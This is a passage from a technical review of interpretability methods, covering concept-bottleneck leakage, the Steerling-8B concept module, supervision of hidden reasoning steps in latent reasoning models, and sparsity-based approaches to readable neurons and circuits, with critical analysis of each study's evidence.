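The first two rows support the paper's title. In both, the listed concepts carried little information about the answer, yet the standard bottleneck was almost perfectly accurate. Most of that accuracy must have come from information that no concept label described. On the 3D shapes, the standard bottleneck even kept information about the camera's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

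The evidence from photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced leakage by less than one percentage point and accuracy by about three. The bird bottleneck leaked little by this measure and kept most of its accuracy under the strongest penalty. But a network can still rely on leakage when the measured amount is low. With the weakest penalty on the 3D shapes, leakage was only 2.5% and accuracy was still 100%. A somewhat stronger penalty cut leakage to 0.2% and accuracy to 32.2%, so the 2.5% leak had apparently been enough to convey the answer.

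The penalty also made corrections more reliable. Correcting many concepts in a standard bottleneck sometimes increased the error. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections, except on the animal photographs, where little information had leaked and all the methods performed about the same.

### When leakage is useful

Leakage can also be useful. A short list of concepts seldom contains everything a task needs, so a strict bottleneck can make a model much less accurate. Some leakage also looks like sound reasoning. In the dataset where uncertainty was the clue, the true value of the concept didn't help predict the answer, but the model's uncertainty about it did. The formal definition counts using that uncertainty as leakage, even though a doctor might reasonably treat an unclear bone spur differently from an obvious one. Parisini and colleagues add that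 leakage between concepts can act as a backup, because the other values may still indicate the right answer when the model gets one concept wrong.

These benefits matter most to someone who only wants good predictions. Someone who reads the concept values to find out why the model gave an answer, or edits them to change the answer, needs each value to match its label. One way to serve both people is to put the unlisted information in a separate channel. Koh and colleagues considered this but saw a drawback. If the extra channel also carries wing colour, changing the wing-colour unit no longer changes all of the network's information about the wings.

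### Bottlenecks for language models

Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts are such a channel. Madsen and colleagues trace the design to a 2024 paper by Ismail and colleagues on generative models. Those models had an unlabelled channel beside the named concepts, and an extra loss encouraged the two to point in different directions. A 2025 paper applied bottlenecks to protein language models. Both papers used far fewer concepts than Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters, 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unlabelled ones. Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked words in blocks of 64 tokens, rather than writing one word after another.

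A language model wrote the concept names, and a smaller classifier assigned concepts to about 11 billion passages of training text. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked how well different names fitted. Across the 34 concepts tested, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, while names written by other people averaged 3.50. In an earlier round covering 100 concepts, 17% of ratings judged the word list incoherent or noisy. The names mostly make sense, but these ratings don't show that the trained network uses the named concepts in its computation.

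### A sum that always comes out right

After its last layer, Steerling-8B has a hidden state h for each token. One small network estimates which named concepts apply and another estimates the unnamed ones. Each concept has its own learned vector, and the model adds these up, weighted by the estimates, into a named part k and an unnamed part u. The remainder is whatever is left:

r = h − k − u

The output layer then reads the sum of all three:

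k + u + r = k + u + (h − k − u) = h

The sum equals the original hidden state exactly, however good or bad the concepts are. Suppose h is (3, 1), k is (2, 0) and u is (0, 2). The remainder, h − k − u, is (1, −1), and the sum of k, u and the remainder is (3, 1). If the concept network fails and gives k as (−5, 7), the remainder becomes (8, −8) and the sum is still (3, 1). Deleting the concept module from the finished model would not change any predicted word.

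In the bird bottleneck, by contrast, the output layer can read only the concept units. Steerling-8B's architecture doesn't force information into the concepts, so any pressure to put it there has to come from training. One loss trains the named part to match the concept labels, and another trains the unnamed part to rebuild whatever the true labels leave out. Madsen and colleagues also randomly dropped some of the remainder during training, at a rate of 0.1 and later 0.3, which breaks the equality and penalises reliance on the remainder.

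To limit leakage, they also replaced the model's own concept predictions with true labels at least half of the time through the first 1.2 trillion tokens of training. This reduced how much the word-prediction loss could shape the named concepts to carry other information. They phased out the replacement over the last 150 billion tokens because true labels aren't available when the model is in use. Their metrics don't measure how much information leaked after that.

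Steerling-8B's developers removed the remainder from a smaller test model, which forced all information through the named and unnamed concepts. The test model's performance on its main task dropped enough that they kept the remainder in Steerling-8B. The concepts evidently missed information that was important for predicting text.

### What the concept score counts

Madsen and colleagues report how much of each prediction comes through concepts. Because the output layer is linear, a word's score is the sum of contributions from the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder. Call these K, U and R. Then

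concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

The average score was 0.876 before instruction tuning and 0.893 after it. But the score counts unnamed concepts the same as named ones. If named concepts contribute 1, unnamed concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the score is 0.9, although named concepts supply only a tenth of the total. In the test without a remainder, the score was 1.0 by definition, and unnamed concepts could still have supplied nearly all of the total.

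Contributions can also cancel. If K is 4, U is −4 and R is 1, the concept contribution is 0.89, but the word's final score is 1, the same as the remainder alone. A more direct test would delete the unnamed part and the remainder, then measure how well the model predicts text from only the named concepts.

The figure for concept recognition is also hard to interpret. The loss was 0.002 per concept, but a low loss is easy to get because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. On held-out text, the labelling classifier assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a network that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The reported loss, rounded to three decimals, doesn't rule out such a network. Readout heads for rare words had the same problem until Dingeto balanced their loss.

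For another metric, a language model rated how well the words that each concept most promotes fit the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning, which suggests that many concept vectors affect the output in roughly the right way. A separate metric measures only linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts. It nearly doubled during instruction tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86, so the two parts became less separate.

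All of these metrics concern the last hidden state, after the transformer layers have done nearly all of the model's computing and only the linear output layer remains. Even perfect scores would therefore not show that the earlier layers reasoned with the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

### Steering with named concepts

Steering, which means adding a concept's vector to the model and reading what it writes, tests more closely whether the model uses the concept. Madsen and colleagues did this for 72 random concepts, and a language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and, separately, for quality. After the first 1.2 trillion tokens of training, steering raised the concept score from 0.03 to 1.07. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a concept score of 0.91 but much better text, with a quality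 score of 1.59 compared with 0.97 for steering. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues link this problem to less common concepts.

They then trained the model to respond to steering. One new loss rewarded the module for detecting the added concept, and another rewarded words typical of that concept. The concept score rose to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. Because training rewarded such words directly, the improvement doesn't show that the model had already been using the concept this way.

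The test also bypasses the additive formula. Madsen and colleagues add the vector to the hidden states of earlier layers, so it passes through the rest of the transformer before reaching the concept module. Changing only a concept's estimated strength in the module can affect the output only if the remainder stays fixed, because recalculating the remainder would return the sum to h.

### What the concepts cost

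Madsen and colleagues tested how much the concept module hurts performance by training two kinds of language model, each with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. In models that predict the next word, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. In models that fill in masked words, it lowered the loss by about 11% without the module and 15% with it. The researchers conclude that the module adds a small penalty that does not grow with scale. All four readability metrics improved with more compute.

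The concept module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, which leaves few for predicting text, but only about 4% in an eight-billion-parameter model. The smallest concept models therefore start at an unusual disadvantage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the faster improvement comes from this disadvantage shrinking, so the improvement doesn't mean that concepts help larger models learn. Their fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

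The full-size comparison is between Steerling-8B and other groups' models. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, with a range of 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%, with a range of 27.9% to 55.4%.

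These gaps could come from the concepts, the smaller training budget, the choice of text or the unusual way the model generates words. At least one cause was unrelated to the concepts. Masking too many words late in the first stage of training lowered scores on a broad knowledge test, and the scores recovered once Madsen and colleagues changed the masking. Separating the causes would take an eight-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the concept module. Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, is in the business of interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability lowers performance only slightly.

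## When hidden reasoning steps are supervised, does the answer depend on them?

Steerling-8B computes its concepts at the very end, when little computation remains. Readability losses can also act on hidden states in the middle of a computation, where later steps could use them, as in latent reasoning models. A language model that reasons in writing produces a word, turns it back into an input vector, and continues. A latent reasoning model instead feeds the last layer's hidden state straight back in as the next input vector, does this a set number of times, and then writes its answer. This is faster than writing out the reasoning, but an overseer gets lists of numbers instead of text.

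### Learning to reason without words

Hidden steps have no known correct values to train towards, so training needs another signal. Coconut, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, starts with a model that writes out its reasoning. Each stage of training replaces one more written step with hidden states, until the model writes only the answer. The loss covers only the remaining text. CODI, by Zhenyi Shen and colleagues, trains a model to reason both in writing and in hidden steps. An extra loss brings the hidden state at one token near the answer closer to its value when the model reasons in writing.

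Neither method specifies which hidden step should hold which part of the reasoning. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason that training Coconut on school mathematics problems sometimes failed. Accuracy generally rose as the number of hidden steps increased from one to four, but with five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In a collapsed model, the hidden steps had become almost identical, with an average distance between them of 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful model of the same size. When the researchers read the collapsed states through the model's output layer, they found mostly numbers and hardly any plus or minus signs.

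### A decoder that writes out each step

SIM-CoT's remedy is a second language model, the decoder, which exists only for training. It receives one hidden state, z_k, without the question, and has to write the k-th step of a correct solution, such as "12 × 3 = 36". If y_(k,t) is the t-th token of that step, the loss is

step loss = −Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_(k,t) | z_k, y_(k,1), …, y_(k,t−1))

total loss = λ₁ × step loss + λ₂ × answer loss

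The decoder's errors also train the main model, so the decoder is in effect a readout head that outputs a line of text. Wei and colleagues remove it after training, which leaves the finished model as fast as before. Anyone who wants to read the steps can keep the decoder.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The last column is for a model trained to write out its reasoning.

| Model | Method | Without decoder | With decoder | Written reasoning |
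|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Training also stayed stable with up to eight hidden steps. The step loss clearly changed the models, since they answered better even after the decoder was removed. But this improvement doesn't show that they use the content the decoder can read.

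The loss also requires less information in each hidden state z_k than it seems to. At every token, the decoder sees the correct earlier tokens of the same step. After "12 × 3 =", a competent language model can predict 36 without z_k, so z_k has to convey the numbers and the operation but not necessarily the result. A larger decoder should depend even less on z_k. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model with CODI, adding a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but decoders with three and eight billion parameters lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. Weaker pressure on z_k can't fully explain the drop, because both scores are below the 52.7% reached without a decoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders' representations are poorly matched to the small model's.

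### Reading steps through the model's own output layer

LOTUS, the method in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026), avoids the problem of the visible earlier tokens. It gives a model 150 blank positions, arranged in six blocks of 25. The network processes all of them together, adds the result to the blank inputs, and repeats this for six loops. After the last loop, the model's ordinary output layer has to predict the tokens of the first step from the first block, those of the second step from the second block, and so on. It has to predict each token without the correct earlier tokens as input, so "36" must be readable at its assigned position.

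A variant, LOTUS-aux, keeps the loops but trains the blocks through a separate decoder, as SIM-CoT does. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the two versions were about equally accurate, at 70.0% and 69.9%, close to the 71.5% for written reasoning. On GPT-2, LOTUS scored 44.1% and LOTUS-aux only 35.5%. The LOTUS-aux decoder ranked the right token first 84.3% of the time when it was given the correct earlier tokens, but 64.5% when it continued from its own output.

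As a matched control for the step loss, Fan and colleagues also trained the looped three-billion-parameter model on the answer loss alone. It solved 63.3% of the problems, so the step loss added 6.7 percentage points. The step loss had a much larger effect on readability. The output layer ranked the correct token first at 70.9% of positions in LOTUS and at 9.4% in the control. The control therefore solved nearly two-thirds of the problems with few steps that the output layer could read. It may hold the steps in another form. LOTUS trained the output layer to read them, so fresh probes on both models would make a fairer comparison. A third model, trained on the step loss alone, scored only 9.1% on the same readability test. This is puzzling because the step loss rewards what the test measures, but the model may have trained badly.

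The answers depend on the looped computation. When the researchers ran the finished LOTUS model for three loops instead of six, accuracy fell to 55.0%, and with one loop to 22.7%. But running fewer loops degrades everything in the hidden states, including any content nobody can read, so these drops don't show that the answers depend on the readable steps. A more precise test would change a state so that it reads as 46 instead of 36 and check whether the answer changes to match.

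Such a test would also help show which solution led to the answer when a problem has more than one valid solution, as many do. Numbers that belong only to an alternative solution appeared among the top five readings somewhere in the LOTUS states 64.0% of the time. When two solutions can be read from the same states, the reading alone doesn't show which one produced the answer.

### A model that describes its own steps

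In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the same model to reason in hidden steps and to explain those steps in words. In their method, self-explainable latent reasoning, the model first answers a question using hidden steps. It then receives those steps again, without the original question or image, and is asked to write out the reasoning in them. Training adds the loss on this description to the loss on the answer.

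The description loss usually improved accuracy. On the same school mathematics test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35.0% with it and 34.0% without it. A version trained in two stages scored 42.5%, or 38.0% if the first stage omitted the loss. On another set of word problems, however, omitting it from the first stage raised accuracy from 49.7% to 52.7%. A model for images and text averaged 63.7% on six tests with the loss and 61.5% without it.

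Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how well each description agreed with the answer, to check whether the descriptions reflect the model's reasoning. For the image model trained in a single stage, agreement averaged 0.49 when the answer was right and 0.26 when it was wrong. The researchers take this gap as a sign that the descriptions contain genuine reasoning. But if answers followed from the described reasoning, wrong answers should follow from faulty descriptions, and agreement should be about as high as for right answers. The low score suggests that the description and answer often disagree when the model makes a mistake. The researchers did not change the hidden steps in this test, so it can't show which of them the answer relied on.

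In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model whose hidden steps are special tokens from a fixed list. A stop-gradient keeps the decoder's loss from changing the model during fine-tuning, but readability still affects training in two other ways. They built the list so that a decoder could recover written reasoning from it, and a later stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model when another model can reach the right answer from the decoded text.

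### Five ways to supervise visual steps

Zhang and colleagues did intervene on the hidden steps. Their models, described earlier, answer questions about images. If h is a hidden vector and v is its target, taken from the relevant part of the image, then

total loss = answer loss + 0.1 × mean squared difference between h and v

They trained five variants, including the one for which they dropped this loss partway through training. All five started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with its image encoder frozen and its language model trainable, and used the same 438,000 questions, each with a box marking the relevant part of its image. The baseline kept the loss throughout. Another added random noise to the image vectors the model received during training. The two-stage variant first matched a wider area around the box and then the box itself, and the three-stage variant put some unsupervised hidden steps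 in between.

Accuracy was measured on 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in cluttered images. New linear probes were also fitted to predict the correct letter from two places: the state that the output layer uses to produce the answer, and the last hidden step that the model feeds back to itself. The final two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the hidden steps were set to zero or replaced with those from another question.

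| Variant | Cosine similarity to target | Accuracy | Probe at answer | Probe at hidden step | Set to zero | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | 69.1% | 32.5% | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Added noise | 0.556 | 71.7% | 66.0% | 41.9% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Loss dropped | 0.464 | 69.6% | 64.9% | 33.0% | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 50.2% | 35.6% | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 48.7% | 34.6% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

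Changing the hidden steps made little difference to the answers. Adding noise at three different strengths had effects of a similar size. The largest shift in any test was an improvement of 4.2 points, or eight questions, which came from adding noise to the three-stage model's hidden steps. In four of the five variants, the model did slightly better with hidden steps from a different question than with its own.

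The probe results are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Four of the five probes at the hidden step scored below 37%, the score from always choosing the most common letter. But each probe had only about 150 training questions for states of 2,048 numbers, and a hidden step could represent the right part of the picture without representing the letter of the right answer.

### How a loss can work through a state the model bypasses

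The models can bypass their hidden steps because they can still access the image and the question when they answer. The answer loss rewards any computation that produces the right letter, and nothing requires that computation to use the supervised vectors.

The extra loss can still affect the answer, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Suppose one weight, a, produces z = a × s at the hidden step and the answer's score, y = a × x, at an image position, so that y doesn't depend on z. Let a = 0.5, s = 1 and x = 2, and let the target for z be 1. The loss (z − 1)² has a gradient of −1 with respect to a, so a training step of size 0.1 raises a to 0.6 and the answer's score from 1.0 to 1.2. Setting z to zero after this step leaves the score at 1.2.

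Corrupting a hidden step in a finished model tests only whether the answer depends on that step. Measuring how the loss changed the shared weights requires a comparison with a model trained without it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 13-point gap between their variants to the loss's effect on shared weights, but all five variants had the loss for at least part of their training, so none is a control. Some of the gap may also come from the design of the stages, because the staged variants generated 16 hidden steps per stage in the corruption tests, while the others generated eight in total.

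### What five points can support

Across the five variants, cosine similarity to the visual target correlates with accuracy at r = −0.94, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence that ranking models by similarity nearly reverses their ranking by accuracy. But the correlation comes largely from the difference between models with stages and models without. The two staged models have high similarity and low accuracy, while the other three have lower similarity and higher accuracy. Among those three, the correlation is positive, at about 0.7, though three points are too few to establish a trend.

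The reported 95% interval for r, from −0.987 to −0.611, reflects only the variation from sampling test questions. Each variant was trained only once, so the interval leaves out variation between training runs and from the choice of variants. The same doubt applies to the finding that the gap between the two probes predicts how a model responds to corrupted steps (r = −0.93 for weak noise). The data do show that a model can match the target more closely and still answer much less accurately. The two-stage model's similarity to the target was 40% higher than the baseline's, but its accuracy was 13 points lower. It also did worse on two other image tests, by about six points on one and one point on the other.

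### Stopping before the hidden steps

The visual models could always use the image instead of their hidden steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether text models need their hidden steps. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each with six hidden steps, on school arithmetic and on two sets of logic puzzles about made-up categories ("every kerpus is a yumpus"). They then ended the reasoning early by inserting its end marker, and compared the resulting answer with the one given after all six steps.

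On the logic puzzles, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps. On average, they needed at most 4% of the steps before the answer stopped changing, while models that reason in writing needed 47% to 98%. On arithmetic, the latent models needed between 23% and 69%. Replacing each hidden step with its average over many problems, which removes problem-specific information, changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.2 percentage points but lowered it on arithmetic by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

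Yet on the harder set of puzzles, Coconut with GPT-2 solved 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately. Coconut had also been trained on written reasoning, though, and the other model had not. To separate the two causes, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after hidden steps. Coconut's advantage disappeared, with the GPT-2 version solving 94.2% of the harder puzzles both with hidden steps and without them. In the CODI models, accuracy with hidden steps and accuracy without them never differed by more than 0.4 points on either set. The benefit had come from how training changed the weights, much as a visual loss can help a model that ignores the supervised vectors.

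The three-mode results for arithmetic are harder to interpret because training for three modes seems to have damaged the hidden reasoning itself. The Llama model with CODI solved 56.0% of the problems when trained in the usual way and 33.7% in the three-mode version. In one of the four models, answering after hidden steps scored 5.9 points higher than answering immediately, and in the other three the difference ranged from −2.4 to +0.9. In an earlier three-mode experiment with the same Llama model and CODI, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues found that hidden steps raised the score by 4.9 points.

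### Reading arithmetic from the hidden steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable reasoning only in the arithmetic models, since only those models depended on their hidden steps. They passed each hidden step through the model's output layer and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens at successive hidden steps included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

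A search program then worked backwards from the answer and checked whether the numbers in a known correct solution appeared in a possible order. It found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of the incorrectly answered ones. As a baseline, the researchers searched for five solutions from unrelated problems each time and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

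The high figures count numbers in the question as part of the solution even if they don't appear in the hidden steps. When those numbers had to appear in the hidden steps, the rate fell from 93% to 65% for the GPT-2 model with Coconut and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models. Those three mostly store intermediate results, and a reader has to work out from the question how the model got them. Longer solutions were also harder to find, with the rate for the GPT-2 model with Coconut falling from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones.

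Neither Coconut nor CODI has a step decoder, so the readability observed in them arose without one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that it may come from the written solutions that both methods use in training. The looped model that Fan and colleagues trained on answers alone showed few readable steps, which fits that explanation, but their test was stricter because it required each token to appear at its assigned position.

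Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the readable intermediate results changed as the arithmetic required. For 93% of the correct answers from the GPT-2 model with Coconut, they could reconstruct a solution in which every step passed at least one of three such checks. For 67%, they could reconstruct one in which every step passed all three. So the hidden steps follow the calculation closely. But changing the question changes every part of the computation at once, so this doesn't prove that the model calculates its answer from the readable numbers.

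Cywiński and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the hidden steps by patching those steps in the Llama model trained with CODI. On three-step problems, the third and fifth hidden steps held the first two intermediate results, and the model needed those results to answer correctly. The answer in that model therefore depended on readable content, even though training had not used a decoder to make the individual steps readable.

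## Do sparsity penalties uncover a mechanism the network already had?

Sparsity penalties limit how many parts of a network can be active or connected. They need no labels, whereas a step decoder needs a written solution for every training problem. Researchers first tried to make single neurons (the units of a layer) readable, and later turned to the connections between them.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

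*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are especially common in language models. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two units but needs to store three features. It can use directions 120 degrees apart:

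- black wings = (1, 0)
- hooked beak = (−0.5, 0.87)
- open water = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the state by that feature's direction, adds up the products and sets negative results to zero. If only black wings are present, the reading is 1 for wings and −0.5 for each of the other two features, which becomes 0. So two units can store three features perfectly as long as only one is present at a time. If wings and beak occur together, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Such collisions matter little when features are rare, because two independent features that each occur in 1% of pictures occur together in only 0.01%.

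However, someone who inspects the first unit will find that all three features change it. If superposition is common, a network penalized into representing one feature per neuron must store fewer features or use more neurons.

### Rewarding and penalising selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need neurons that favour one class of object. They measured each unit's average response to every class and computed a selectivity index:

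SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the average response to the unit's favourite class, μ_rest is the average response to all the others, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 for crows and 1 for other birds scores about 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then trained networks with

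total loss = classification loss − α × mean SI

so that a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, α = −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost about 2% in accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest strength tested, and to about 25% at α = 5. These figures are averages over 20 runs per setting, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain them.

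A network could satisfy the penalty with a rotation like the one that mixed wings and beaks earlier. Each unit would become less selective, but some combination of units would be as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

The researchers first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure that ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the representations, penalised networks should have been about as close to ordinary networks as to each other. In ResNet18, they were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest. Some of this extra distance could arise if ordinary networks differ more among themselves than penalised networks do.

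In a second, more direct check, they searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, which a rotation can't explain. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which sit just before the linear output layer that separates the classes, so class information has to be easily readable there. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the earlier representations, while much of the selectivity near the output survived in combinations of units.

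None of this shows that neurons with a single meaning are harmful. A neuron that responds only to black wings has a single meaning but low class selectivity, because many species have black wings.

### Clear neurons with other features behind them

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to produce neurons with one meaning by changing the network's design instead of its loss. They replaced the usual non-linear function in a transformer's feedforward layers, which process each token separately between attention layers. The replacement, the softmax linear unit, computes

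SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large values then suppress smaller ones. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, so a feature spread over many neurons becomes weak.

On its own, the new function made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it restored nearly all of the lost performance. To measure interpretability, team members looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from, and decided within a minute or two whether one idea explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the new function raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Only 60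 neurons were tested per model, so this difference of about five neurons could easily be chance.

The normalisation step may also have allowed superposition to return. It rescales the layer's output, which can strengthen features that had become weak because they were spread out. One team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew which examples were which, but it is consistent with the network keeping other features in small values. Anyone who read only the clear neurons would miss those features. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it isn't.

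### Equal loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied networks with features known in advance. Each input contained on average eight of 512 possible features, compressed into 64 numbers. A network with 1,024 neurons had to recover the strength of each feature. The researchers showed the network one feature at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

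Networks trained with different learning rates (step sizes) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature. At the highest rate, 503 features had one such neuron each and another five had two each. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the networks used strikingly different algorithms, but could not work out the algorithm in the networks whose neurons mixed the most features.

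The monosemantic neurons had negative offsets. A negative offset keeps a neuron inactive until its input passes a threshold, which filters out weak interference from other features. Starting the offsets at about −1 therefore produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. The standard sparsity penalty, L1, adds the sizes of all the neurons' activations to the loss. At its best strength, it gave similar results. A weaker penalty left more mixed neurons, and a stronger one hurt performance on the task.

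Training these networks could end in either of two kinds of solution, and the penalty or the starting offsets influenced which one it reached. The penalty therefore did not uncover a clear mechanism beneath a messy one. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively believe that no path of equal loss connects the two kinds of solution, because if one did, the number of monosemantic neurons would have kept changing after the loss levelled off.

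Whether clearer neurons came with a higher loss depended on how many neurons the network had. With 16 to 128 neurons for the 512 features, networks that started with negative offsets reached the same loss as the others. Their loss was slightly higher with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lower with more than 512. Even the clearest networks kept about 65 mixed neurons. A language model probably has far more features than neurons, and toy networks with fewer neurons than features gave mixed results, so these results don't settle whether a language model's neurons could be made clearer without raising its loss. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, cites findings in both directions and considers the question open.

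### Cutting the connections

Another approach is to limit what each neuron can mix by removing most of its connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, which they trained on Python code. They started with dense weights and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. They also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero at many points in the network. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many places.

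The team then looked for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one task. The team wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. They gave every node a switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the main stream of hidden states. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training text. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the switches to minimise

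pruning loss = task loss + k × number of nodes left on

where k sets how strongly pruning favours small circuits. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The simplest circuit chooses the closing quote. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

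1. The first feedforward layer reads the opening token, which is a bracket followed by a quote. One neuron becomes positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a quote is there. A second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look. The last token in the string sends out a constant query, and the opening quote is the position that matches it.
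3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the last token. A positive value raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Other circuits are harder to isolate. One that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, excluding the parts the team left out of its description.

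On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on training text. This comparison can't show whether the sparse model computes anything differently. Rotating the hidden states of an ordinary transformer leaves its output unchanged but can turn one connection between two units into many. A dense model might therefore close strings by the same steps as the sparse model, but along directions that don't line up with single units, so pruning its units would still give a large circuit.

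Better evidence comes from using a circuit to predict the whole model's behavior. In the bracket circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and the size of this average represents the nesting depth. The team predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability did too, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way, although long lists could also confuse them for other reasons.

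Weight-sparse models have readable circuits, but Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste that capacity.

### What pruning can invent

Pruning relies on the assumption that the full model uses the same small set of nodes that can perform the task alone. The OpenAI team supported this by freezing only those nodes, which badly damaged performance on the task. But they acknowledge that freezing every other node at its average is a lenient test. A stricter test would give each supposedly irrelevant node values it takes on random text, and their early results suggested that this test was much harder to pass.

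In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks the sparse models again had smaller circuits, and on the third only some of them did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests showed that they could be inaccurate descriptions of what the model does.

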